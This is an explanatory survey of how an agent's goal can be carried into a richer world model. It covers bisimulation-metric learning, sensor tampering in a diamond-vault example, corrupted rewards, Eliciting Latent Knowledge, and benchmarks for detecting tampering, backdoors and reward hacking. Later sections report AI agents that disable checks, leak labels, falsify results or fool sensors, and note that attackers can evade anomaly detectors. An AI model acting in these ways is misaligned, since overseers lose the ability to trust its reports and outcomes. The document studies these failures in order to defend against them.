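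Zhang and colleagues also ran a transfer experiment, but it changed the reward and kept the representation fixed, which is the opposite of an ontology shift. They trained an encoder while a simulated robot learned to walk, froze it, and found that its codes were good enough to train new policies for standing and running. A theorem in the paper explains this result by showing that an encoder that matches the metric exactly keeps everything that causally affects the reward, so it also serves any new reward that depends on some of the same causes. They add that codes learned for walking would not help a robot pick up objects, because the encoder would ignore the objects.

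Training an encoder on the old goal has a drawback for carrying that goal over. The encoder discards distinctions the goal did not use, including some that a person might want to judge. For example, if a diamond maximizer's codes reflected only its old reward, they would not record the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14, so it could not report that difference to its programmers.

### Random pairing instead of transport

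The distance in *MICo*, short for "matching under independent couplings", removes the transport problem without assuming bell curves. Instead of looking for the cheapest way to pair the next states of x with those of y, MICo pairs them at random:

U(x, y) = |r_π(x) − r_π(y)| + γ · E[ U(x′, y′) ]

where x′ and y′ are independent draws of the next states. One observed step from x and one from y are therefore enough for an unbiased estimate of the target. For n states, the cost of an exact calculation grows roughly as n⁴, compared with n⁵ times the number of actions for the bisimulation metric. MICo also keeps a value bound, |V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ U(x, y).

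But random pairing can put a state at a positive distance from itself. The earlier states g (always rewarded) and b (never rewarded) have U(g, b) = 10 for γ = 0.9. Suppose a third state, c, gives no reward and then leads to g with probability 0.9 and to b with probability 0.1. Two independent draws from c differ 18 per cent of the time, so U(c, c) = 0.9 × 0.18 × 10 = 1.62. If a fourth state, p, gives no reward and always leads to g, then U(c, p) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. If an old model contained both c and p, and a new model contained an exact copy of c, an agent that gave each new state the score of the nearest old state would therefore give the copy p's score instead of c's.

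The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average of the two self-distances, which gives the reduced distance

U(x, y) − ½ U(x, x) − ½ U(y, y)

The copy of c is now at distance 0 from c and 0.09 from p, so the match is correct. But the values of c and p differ by 0.9, ten times their reduced distance, so the value bound no longer holds. The paper proves with a similar example that the bound can fail. In its experiments on randomly generated MDPs, the reduced distance still exceeded the gap in value on average.

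In the learned version, the length of a code represents the state's self-distance, and the angle between two codes represents their reduced distance:

U(x, y) ≈ ½ ( ‖z(x)‖² + ‖z(y)‖² ) + β · angle( z(x), z(y) )

with β = 0.1. The target is the difference between two observed rewards plus γ times U for the two observed next states. A separate copy of the network, which the program updates only occasionally, calculates that U so that the target does not move with every step.

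Adding this loss to five existing agents consistently improved their performance in experiments on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. On 12 image-based control tasks, SAC with the MICo loss did best. Replacing DBC's own loss with MICo's raised DBC's performance to the level of plain SAC, an early sign that DBC's metric helped less than its original tests suggested.

### Learning from the best actions

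To train codes with their policy similarity metric, which compares best actions instead of rewards, Agarwal and colleagues first compute the distances d\* between states on the best paths through pairs of solved training tasks. They turn each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, Γ(x, y) = exp(−d\*(x, y)/β). For each state y in one task, the closest state x̃ in the other becomes its partner, and the encoder minimises

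−log( Γ(x̃, y) · e^{λs(x̃, y)} / [ Γ(x̃, y) · e^{λs(x̃, y)} + Σ_{x′} (1 − Γ(x′, y)) · e^{λs(x′, y)} ] )

Here s measures how closely two codes point in the same direction, λ sets how strongly differences in s affect the loss, and the sum runs over the other states x′. The loss is small when y's code points the same way as its partner's and away from the rest. If a state x′ is almost as good a match, its weight 1 − Γ is close to zero, so the loss hardly pushes its code away from y's. This is called contrastive training, and it is not designed to reproduce the distances themselves.

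The main test was a simple game in which a block must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The game has 286 versions, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The agent learned from 18 of them and then tried the other 268. The table gives the percentage of those 268 that it solved, averaged over 100 runs. In the wide layout, the training versions surround most of the test versions, while in the narrow layout the agent has to extrapolate. For the last column, the training versions were chosen at random.

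| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Copying actions by exact bisimulation distance | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Randomly altered images | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Altered images and learned bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Altered images and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Adding a reward-based metric to the altered images made the agent perform worse. The metric grouped states by their distance from the start, but the right moment to jump depends on the distance to the obstacle. Policy similarity grouped the states correctly because states equally far from the obstacle have the same best actions.

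The training loss affected scores as much as the metric did. In the wide layout, Agarwal and colleagues' agent scored 87.0 per cent when the encoder learned policy similarity through contrastive training, but only 17.5 per cent when it was trained to reproduce the distances directly, as DBC does with its own target. For the reward-based metric, direct matching did better, scoring 41.4 per cent against 23.1 for contrastive training. An agent's score is therefore weak evidence about a metric unless the experiment also varies how the encoder learns it.

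In an experiment on simulated robots with distracting video backgrounds, the agents trained with two videos and were tested with 30 new ones. The researchers used previously trained policies to approximate the best actions. Agents that started from those same policies scored 829 on a walking task with policy similarity and 709 without it. On a running task, they scored 282 with it and 219 without it.

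### Codes that collapse or explode

Learned metrics also fail in ways that exact ones do not. Suppose an untrained agent in the four-cell corridor always heads left. If it starts in any of the first three cells, it never receives a reward, so the on-policy distances between those cells are zero and the encoder may give all three the same code. A policy that reads only the codes then cannot act differently in the three cells, which makes it harder for the agent to find the reward that would make those distances nonzero. The original bisimulation metric does distinguish the cells, because heading right would bring rewards at different times.

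Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse and work out how it depends on the rewards. If moves are deterministic, the average distance between two states drawn from the agent's experience equals the average difference in their rewards, divided by 1 − γ. Suppose one step in a thousand gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Two random steps then differ in reward by about 0.002 on average, so for γ = 0.99 the average distance is about 0.2, out of a maximum of 100.

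Codes can also grow without limit. If the dynamics model predicts next codes that lie further apart than any real ones, the target distance grows. The encoder spreads the codes out to match it, and the dynamics model then learns from these more widely spread codes. Exact distances cannot grow this way because they have a fixed maximum.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose three repairs:

- Limit the length of every code, including predicted ones, to half the largest possible distance. With a maximum distance of 10, no code may be longer than 5, so no two codes can be more than 10 apart.
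- Add a curiosity reward for steps whose outcome the dynamics model predicted badly, so that rewards differ before the agent finds the real one.
- Train a second network to infer the agent's action from the codes before and after it, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the agent can control.

The researchers tested the repairs on a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent earned a reward only within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC's codes grew uncontrollably in length and it failed, but limiting their length was enough to solve the task. Plain SAC also solved it. When the researchers added random numbers to the inputs, plain SAC failed, but DBC with both the length limit and the curiosity reward still worked. In a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every method without the curiosity reward scored close to zero, and DBC with the curiosity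 reward but no length limit was unstable.

These repairs change what the distances mean. The curiosity reward becomes part of the comparison, so two states can be far apart because one of them surprised the agent. This effect should fade as the agent's predictions improve. The third repair keeps information unrelated to reward, which may help after an ontology shift, when new rewards are missing.

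*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) introduces action-bisimulation, a metric based entirely on what the agent can control. It needs no rewards, but it would presumably assign a small distance between a diamond and a piece of glass that the agent can move in the same ways.

### What a large comparison found

Most of the early papers judged their metrics by the agent's final score, although each method also changed other parts of the learner. Luo and colleagues compared five metric-learning methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 combinations of task and noise. In each task, the agent controlled a simulated robot using either images or direct measurements of its joints, and the noise ranged from distracting videos to random numbers.

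They also measured directly how well an encoder ignores noise. Let Pos be the average distance between the codes of two observations that show the same underlying state with different noise, and Neg the average distance between the codes of two randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

The factor is 1 for an encoder that ignores noise perfectly and 0 for one that places noisy versions of the same state no closer together than random pairs of states. If Neg is 4 and Pos is 1, the factor is 0.6.

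DBC came last overall. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no behavioural metric, were strong competitors. The grey video backgrounds that earlier papers had used as their main test were hardly more difficult for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones. SimSR, a newer method, did best on joint measurements, but its success depended largely on a loss for predicting the next code. RAP did best on images, but Luo and colleagues note that its published settings almost switch metric learning off.

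Adding layer normalisation, a simple change to the network, often mattered more than the choice of metric. Layer normalisation rescales the entries of each code to a standard average and spread. With it, DeepMDP's score on a difficult robot-finger task rose from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, about the same as SimSR's 917. DBC scored below 100 on that task with or without it.

To isolate the effect of the metrics, the researchers collected data with SAC and trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone. The resulting codes filtered out some noise, but less than codes trained only to predict the next code. Adding a metric loss to the prediction loss generally did not improve the codes further. These results remove most of the support that the robot experiments had given to learned metrics, but they do not overturn MICo's results on Atari, because the tests cover only robot movement with one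 base algorithm.

One reason is that on-policy metrics can react to noise even when the policy is optimal. Suppose two images show the same state against different backgrounds. With γ = 0.9, one action gives a reward of 1 now, and another gives 1.11 a step later, so both are worth 1. An optimal policy may choose the first action against one background and the second against the other. The on-policy distance between the images is then 1 + 0.9 × 1.11 = 2. The original metric gives 0 because it compares the images under the same action.

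The comparison also does not show whether learned distances are accurate enough to carry scores over. An encoder can have a perfect denoising factor and still put different states at the wrong distances. SimSR's codes all have length 1, and its distance between them never exceeds 2, so it cannot represent a behavioural distance of 10. Applying the bounded-difference rule to such compressed distances would force the scores of very different states too close together and give narrow ranges even where the old scores barely constrain the new ones.

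Luo and colleagues recommend designing metrics that add something beyond prediction and normalisation. In 2026, Toso and colleagues proposed training a world model to predict its own codes, then training a second encoder to turn those codes into smaller ones with bisimulation-like distances. The agent plans using the smaller codes. Luo and colleagues built their isolated test to determine whether an encoder like this adds anything that better prediction would not.

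### Changed cameras and borrowed encoders

Some experiments come closer to an ontology shift by changing the representation itself. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose camera may move or whose sensors may be replaced. They describe each such arrangement by a context θ, which the agent knows, and train an encoder z that takes the observation and the context. For any states s and t, and contexts θ₁ and θ₂, the codes should satisfy three conditions:

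- Within one context, the codes of s and t are as far apart as the metric requires, d(s, t).
- The codes of s in θ₁ and s in θ₂ are identical.
- The codes of s in θ₁ and t in θ₂ are also d(s, t) apart.

The loss is the sum of the squared violations. It also compares different states across contexts, so 100 recorded states in two contexts give 200 codes and up to 19,900 pairs to learn from.

A simulator makes this possible because it can show the same state in both contexts, so the training data already contain the correct match between old and new observations, which an ontology map is supposed to find. Mahajan and Zhang also assume that no observation can come from two different states. De Blanc's corridor breaks this assumption because cells 2 and 3 look the same.

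They prove that if the encoder's distances are wrong by at most δ, and the agent treats codes within ε of each other as one state, its estimate of the optimal value is off by at most

2(ε + δ) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − c) )

where c is the weight of the future in their version of the metric, whose distances run from 0 to 1 if rewards do. For γ = c = 0.9 and very fine groups, an error of 0.01 in the distances allows an error of 2 in values that run from 0 to 10. Making the groups finer cannot remove the part that comes from δ.

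Two separately trained encoders can also be linked afterwards without a behavioural metric. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, take the encoder from one agent and the controller, the part that chooses actions, from another. They collect anchors, which are pairs of observations that show the same situation in each agent's version of the task. Then they fit a map from one agent's codes to the other's:

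z₂ ≈ R · z₁ + b

where R is a matrix and b a fixed shift. To find anchors, they either recolour recorded images or replay the same actions in both versions from the same random starting point. The replay works only if the environment is deterministic.

In a car-racing game, an encoder trained on red backgrounds and a controller trained on green ones scored 157 when the researchers connected them directly and 859 with the map. With the same controller, an encoder for a more distant camera scored 152 directly and 714 with the map. An earlier method from the same group, *R3L* (2024), describes observations by how they relate to the anchors, so all agents' codes share one format. It scored 810 in the first case and 527 in the second, but its agents have to use that format from the start of training.

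The map did much worse in a game of landing a spacecraft, where many combined agents fell far short of normally trained ones. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a slight mismatch between codes is enough to send the craft off course and make it crash. A map that fits well enough on average for driving may therefore fail in tasks where small errors build up.

An agent that changes its world model but keeps its sensors could get anchors more easily, because it could feed every recorded image to both encoders. A map from new codes to old ones would then serve as φ, and the old reward predictor could score the new model's predicted futures. The racing results, like the interpretability work that Lang and Forré cite, suggest that a linear map is worth trying. But both racing agents had learned to represent much the same game. If the old encoder gives two situations the same code and the new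 one separates them, a map trained to reproduce the old codes will send both to the same code again.

### Carrying a goal into a richer model

None of these experiments carries an agent's goal into a richer model of the same world. Zhang and colleagues changed the goal and kept the encoder. Agarwal and colleagues carried over choices of action. Ricciardi and colleagues joined an existing controller to a different encoder, but a controller contains no separate specification of its goal. Mahajan and Zhang's agent learned to cope with new observations, but the reward was available throughout its training.

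A direct test would begin with an agent whose utility function scores the states of a small world model. The researchers would then use the same observations to train a larger model that splits some old states and adds others, and transfer the scores without showing the agent any rewards for the new states. The agent would plan in the larger model to maximise the transferred scores, and the researchers would evaluate the outcome using a true utility function that they had withheld. The agent would have to optimise hard enough to seek out states where the transferred scores were wrong.

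## When the sensors can be tampered with

A metric that compares observations can't distinguish a state the agent has brought about from one its sensors report only because the agent tampered with them. This limitation matters because the new model has no rewards, which makes observations the obvious thing to compare.

Suppose an agent guards a diamond in a vault and watches it through a camera. Its old model has two states, "diamond" with a score of 1 and "no diamond" with a score of 0. The new model has three:

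- Real: the diamond is in the vault, and the camera shows it.
- Fake: the diamond is gone, and a picture of it hangs in front of the camera.
- Empty: the diamond is gone, and the camera shows a bare pedestal.

For now the agent can only wait, which changes nothing. As with the two corridors, differing readings count as 1 and γ = 0.9. The real and fake states give the same reading now and at every later step, so

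d(real, fake) = 0 + 0.9 · d(real, fake)

and the only solution is 0. Both are at distance 10 from the empty state. The old "diamond" state is likewise at distance 0 from both, so copying the nearest old score gives the fake a 1. The bounded-difference rule does the same, because it requires |U(fake) − 1| ≤ 0. Its range of permitted scores, which should be wide for doubtful states, has shrunk to a single number. An agent that asks a person only about wide ranges would never ask about the fake.

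A reward computed from the camera leads to the same result, since it is equal in any two states with the same readings. De Blanc's fitted map fails too. Only one old state produces a picture of a diamond. If φ translates the fake to that state with probability w, the sensor term of his loss is −log w, which is smallest at w = 1. The same term correctly matched the right ends of the two corridors.

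### Weighing the diamond

Now give the agent a second action, weighing, which reads a scale under the pedestal. The scale shows "heavy" in the real state and "light" in the other two. The metric takes the worst case over actions, so

d(real, fake) = max( 0 + 0.9 · d(real, fake), 1 + 0.9 · d(real, fake) ) = 10

The metric now distinguishes the fake from the diamond, but it doesn't show that the fake is worthless. The fake has the same camera reading as the real state and the same scale reading as the empty one, and it is 10 away from both. Copying the nearest state's score therefore produces a tie, and the bounded-difference rule allows the fake any score from −9 to 10. Somebody still has to decide that the scale matters more than the camera, for instance by defining the goal through experiments such as weighing.

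The test also has to expose the fake quickly. If the fake gives the same readings as the diamond for n steps, whatever the agent does, the distance between them is at most 10 · 0.9ⁿ. A fake that takes 44 steps to expose is therefore within 0.1 of the diamond, and the rule gives it a score of at least 0.9.

An on-policy metric may miss the difference between real and fake even when a quick, conclusive test exists, because the distance depends on how often the policy runs the test. If the policy only ever waits, the distance is 0 again, even though the scale is still available. If the policy weighs with probability p at each step, the expected difference per step is p and the distance is 10p. For an agent that weighs once in a hundred steps on average, the fake is 0.1 from the diamond.

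Most learned metrics, including those in DBC and MICo, are on-policy, so training tends to make this problem worse. If the reward comes from the camera, weighing earns nothing extra, and maximising reward doesn't require the policy to keep doing it. As weighing becomes rarer, the distance falls towards zero and the encoder moves the two codes together. The corridor agent that always headed left was in a similar loop, but it could escape if a chance step to the right found the reward, whereas here no camera reward will ever reveal the mistake.

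Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's second network, which infers the agent's actions from the codes, would help if the agent hung the picture itself. The two codes would then have to differ, because otherwise the network couldn't distinguish hanging the picture from waiting. The network wouldn't help if a thief hung the picture.

### When the scale is corrupt too

An agent that can hang a picture may also be able to put a stone of the right weight on the pedestal. Every available action then gives the same readings as it would with the diamond there, so the distance between the two states returns to zero even under the metric over all actions. An X-ray scanner would distinguish the states again until the agent found a way to fool it. Each new sensor makes a complete fake harder, which may be enough if guarding the diamond is easier than faking it. But the outcome still depends on whether the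 agent is ingenious enough to fool all the sensors.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked when an agent can learn the true reward from readings that may be corrupt. In their model, a state s has a true reward R(s), but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s( R(s) )

where C is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a boat-racing game in which an agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets over and over. Its observed reward was high, and it lost every race.

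If C can be anything, no agent can do well in general. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each possible world with one where the true reward is 1 − R(s) but the corruption produces the same readings. An agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way. Its true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t, so a higher total in one means a lower total in the other. In the vault, one such pair is a world where the camera is right and a world where it shows a diamond exactly when there is none.

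The agent can still do badly when corruption is limited. Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They construct a family of such worlds in which the agent can lose 1 − 1/n in reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1. Even an agent that aims to maximise the true reward, and treats the readings only as evidence about it, can lose this much. Once it has visited every state, it settles on a preferred one, and its evidence is equally consistent with a world where that state is corrupt.

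They considered assuming that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount, which would have made the problem easier. They rejected the assumption because all their examples violate it.

The problem arises because each state provides information only about its own reward. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose the agent can observe both rewards from either state, and sees 0 and 1 each time. Those must be the true rewards, because at least one of the states is not corrupt.

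Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for cases where an agent can learn about a state's reward from other states. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state provided it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the reports must be correct. In either case, the agent's average loss per step falls to zero. In practice, decoupled feedback might come from a person carefully evaluating a described situation, or from stories that convey what people value.

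A person in a laboratory could tell the agent that a vault with a picture in front of the camera is worth 0, and the picture couldn't corrupt that message. But the theorem assumes that the agent and its informants share one list of states, and after an ontology shift, the person may have no description for the state the agent needs to ask about. A majority vote also doesn't help if the evaluator makes the same mistake wherever they are, like an expert who can't tell a good forgery from a diamond.

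### Why a better model makes this worse

The old vault model had no state in which the camera shows a diamond but the vault is empty, so whoever wrote the goal had no reason to rule that state out. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" described the same state, and the goal could have meant either. The new model distinguishes them, much as the discovery of neutrons distinguished carbon-12 from carbon-14.

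The fake is more dangerous than an unfamiliar isotope because the agent can also use the new model to work out how to produce it. It couldn't do this with the old model, which didn't predict what a picture in front of the lens would do. If the fake has inherited the diamond's score, hanging the picture may now be the easiest way to get a top score. A better model of physics makes more fakes possible, including some that the people who wrote the goal couldn't recognise even if someone described them. A map can also be wrong when nobody tampers with the sensors, but tampering gives the agent a way to seek out the errors.

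### Asking the model what it knows

The fullest treatment of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which introduced the problem that Viteri's proposal tries to solve. Its main example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A learned predictor takes the camera's video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will record next. People judge these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best, which may be a plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing copy.

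To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train it only on cases they understand, and must hope it also answers truthfully in the others.

At least two very different reporters would perform perfectly in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities.

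- The direct translator turns the predictor's variables into the person's. For example, the predictor may record what is at every point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable accordingly.
- The human simulator passes on only the video and the actions, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

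After a convincing swap, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there. But people choose training questions that they can answer correctly, and on those the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If the labellers make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

The human simulator is also a map from the AI's states to a person's states. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any mapping between the two models may find the simulator, because the simulator translates the observations correctly and infers the rest as a human would. It maps the real and fake vaults to the same human state, as an observation-based metric does.

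Better data would help if it contained correctly labelled cases that the human simulator gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to collect such cases and find a counterexample to each.

A trusted person could tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that people could think of. The trusted person exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right and passes the training. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on facts nobody knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

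AI assistants could teach people those facts by speeding up science. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network to predict may produce knowledge with less computing than any process that also makes the knowledge understandable. With the same amount of computing, the predictor could continue to hold more knowledge than the people and their assistants.

People could also adopt whichever world model predicts best and use it to label the data. But the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People would then face an ontology shift themselves, and it isn't clear how they could use the model to label anything except the observations.

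These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training in practice, and they want a method that works either way.

### Could a smoothness rule catch the fake?

After the report came out, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One of those described in its *ELK prize results* penalises a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little, which closely resembles the bounded-difference rule.

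In a hypothetical series of ten thefts, the robber puts a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. Raising the screen takes one second in the first theft, half a second in the second, and so on, until in the tenth it happens entirely between two frames. The diamond is gone every time, and the direct translator's answer hardly changes. The human simulator reports a theft the first nine times, then reports that all is well. A distance between observations has the same flaw, because the distance between the tenth theft and an untouched vault is zero. A distance between the predictor's internal states might correctly place the tenth theft next to the ninth.

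The Alignment Research Center objects that such a distance may not track changes in the world. A predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, and inserting the word "not" into one of them would change the list only slightly but its meaning a lot. The direct translator's answers would then change more abruptly than the human simulator's, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

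A behavioural distance avoids this difficulty, since "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" should lead to different predictions however the model stores them. But the predictions must be about something the tampering doesn't hide.

### Experiments on detecting tampering

If the predictor's internal state does record the tampering, we may be able to train a detector for it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test this. Each text comes with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome. The measurements are always right in the trusted part of the data, but the untrusted part includes fakes, which are texts where every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't happen. The task is to turn a language model that predicts the measurements into a detector of fakes, without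 using the true outcome of any untrusted text.

One dataset consists of Python programs that simulate a vault. The vault is a list containing a Diamond object, and a protector and a robber each run a few commands on it. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include "Diamond". In one fake, the protector overwrites the functions that report shine and contents, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent were fakes.

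The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector ranks a random real success above a random fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The technique that worked most widely in these tests uses disagreement between sensors. A botched attempt at tampering leaves some measurements positive and others negative. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to recognise these mixed cases, hoping it would also recognise successful tampering. The table also shows how well the underlying models predicted individual measurements, since a model that can't predict them may not represent the outcome at all.

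| Dataset | AUROC for predicting a measurement | How the detectors did |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a Python vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit and may deceive its auditor | 0.92 | The probe for botched tampering did best but was far from perfect |
| Texts rewritten according to a list of conditions | 0.84 | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
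| Programs with test cases | 0.77 | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The stories give the clearest support for Christiano and colleagues' worry. A probe trained on the true outcomes told real successes from fakes almost perfectly, so the model contained the information needed to do this. But some probes trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, ranking fakes above real successes more often than not.

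All of these fakes were fixed in advance. No agent was looking for fakes that the detectors would miss, as a strong optimiser would.

Later work has tried to detect unusual processing inside a model without assuming what tampering looks like. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models that answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the question and follow a faulty rule when "Bob" does. The detector records the mean μ and covariance Σ of a list of internal features x on easy Alice questions. For a new question it computes

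√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

and treats a large result as a warning. This is again a distance between states, but it compares what happens inside the model instead of the readings that follow.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that such detectors were only recognising the name. They repeated the test with 16 names of each kind and kept the test names out of the detector's trusted data. One standard detector did the same as before or worse on every task except modular addition. Detectors that could also use unlabelled test questions reached average AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.94. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the averages on non-arithmetic tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to guessing. Tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others, so combining detectors would probably help little.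 Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

An attacker can also evade detectors that read internal states by crafting inputs that produce normal-looking states. Instead of reading these states, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how its error on each input changes. If the model handles a new input the same way as some trusted examples, its errors on them should rise and fall together. The detector flags the input if they don't.

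Keenan and colleagues tested this on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Their method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence across seven attacks on image models, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models its AUROC was at least 0.98, even when the models had been altered to hide the backdoor from other detectors. These results are much better than those on quirky models, but a planted trigger may be easier to separate from normal processing than a plan to deceive a camera.

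Other recent work tries to detect reward hacking, where a system earns reward by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. *RH-Detect* (2026) uses language models as detectors. The best three reached an AUROC of 0.96, and the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, reached 0.817. The four stronger detectors were nearly perfect on reward tampering but did worst on a small set of cases where the system exploited its environment. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that, on one benchmark, signs of hacking often appear inside a model before they show in its final output. A monitor could therefore flag the hacking before the model finishes its answer.

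Early warning is especially useful for agents that improve themselves. According to *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026), researchers have already documented agents that disable checks, leak the correct labels or falsify intermediate results. An agent that rewrites its own harness, the software around the model, passes such changes on to its later versions, where they can accumulate.

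A tampering detector could also be part of the comparison signal. Suppose it outputs 0.1 for the real vault and 0.9 for the fake, and the metric adds the 0.8 difference at every step. The two states are then 8 apart even under a policy that never weighs, because the detector runs whatever the agent does. The metric would separate them only as long as the detector stays accurate for the states that the agent seeks out.

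## Wrong mappings that pass the similarity test

A mapping can reverse a goal even if nobody tampers with the sensors. For example, an agent might control a light in a sealed room. Its only action, "toggle", switches the light from off to on or from on to off, and no sensor reports the result. The agent's goal is to have the light on, so U(on) = 1 and U(off) = 0.

The new model also has two states, lit and dark, and toggling swaps them. In the matrices below, the first row and column stand for on or lit, and the second for off or dark. T, the transition matrix for toggling, is the same in both models.

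```
     T            correct φ        swapped φ
  ( 0  1 )        ( 1  0 )         ( 0  1 )
  ( 1  0 )        ( 0  1 )         ( 1  0 )
```

In de Blanc's method, a map φ fits if φ⁻¹Tφ equals T. The correct map fits perfectly, and so does the swapped map. The swapped map is its own inverse and T is also a swap, so φ⁻¹Tφ is three swaps, which is the same as one. The swapped map translates "lit" as "off", toggling turns "off" into "on", and "on" translates back as "dark", as the new model predicts. But the swapped map gives the lit room a score of 0 and the dark room a score of 1, so the agent now wants the light off.

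De Blanc's requirements for φ don't decide between the two maps. Both match identical models state for state, and his first requirement rules out using the names of the states. A map that returned "on" and "off" with probability one half each would at least leave the agent indifferent, but its loss is 4 log 2 (about 2.8), while the two confident maps have a loss of zero. Hill climbing will therefore settle on one of the confident maps, and its starting point determines which one.

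A bisimulation metric does slightly better here because it makes the problem detectable. With no rewards or readings to compare, all states are at distance 0 from each other, including "on" and "off". The old goal's scores for those two states differ by 1, so the goal already breaks the bounded-difference rule, and a program that checks the rule can detect this.

### What the dynamics can and cannot settle

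The swapped map fits because it commutes with toggling, meaning that the order of the two operations makes no difference. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, prove that commuting maps are the only source of ambiguity in a closely related problem. A program sees images of a hidden state z and knows the rule m by which the state changes. It has to learn which image shows which state. Ahuja and colleagues assume that every change of state changes the image. The program can then be wrong only by an invertible map a for which

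a(m(z)) = m(a(z)) for every z

and no amount of further data can rule out such a map. For example, if doubling every length in a physical system simply doubles the lengths that the rule predicts, the program can't learn the unit of measurement.

The theorem also applies if we add a camera to the sealed room. The images are bright or dark, and the old model specifies only that toggling swaps "on" and "off". The program can label the bright image "on" or "off" and will predict every later image correctly either way. A new sensor therefore doesn't determine which map is correct unless the old model already specifies what the readings mean.

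More actions can help, because a wrong map passes the test only if it commutes with all of them. Suppose the old model is the four-cell corridor without its end sensors, and the new model has the same four cells. A mirror-image map sends new cell 1 to old cell 4 and new cell 2 to old cell 3. Moving right takes the agent from new cell 1 to new cell 2 but leaves it in place at old cell 4, so the map doesn't commute with "right". This action alone rules out every wrong matching, because cell 4 is the only cell where "right" leaves the agent in place, cell 3 is the only other cell from which it leads to cell 4, and so on down the corridor.

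This works only if "left" and "right" mean the same in both models. If the agent gets new motors and nobody knows which motor is which, the mirror map fits perfectly with the two actions swapped. Ahuja and colleagues call this imitation, because one rule looks like another after a change of description. The lax bisimulation metric has the same weakness, because it lets different actions match. If the sensor reports only "end" or "not end", the ordinary metric still distinguishes the two ends of the corridor, but the lax metric puts them at distance zero.

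According to *Identifiable Representation and Model Learning for Latent Dynamic Systems* (2024), a later theorem shows that if each hidden variable can be influenced separately, only the order and scale of the variables remain unknown, although in practice one input may affect several variables over time. Prediction doesn't require knowing the order or scale. But a goal of raising one particular variable depends on knowing which one it is, and the goal may be reversed if the unknown scale can be negative.

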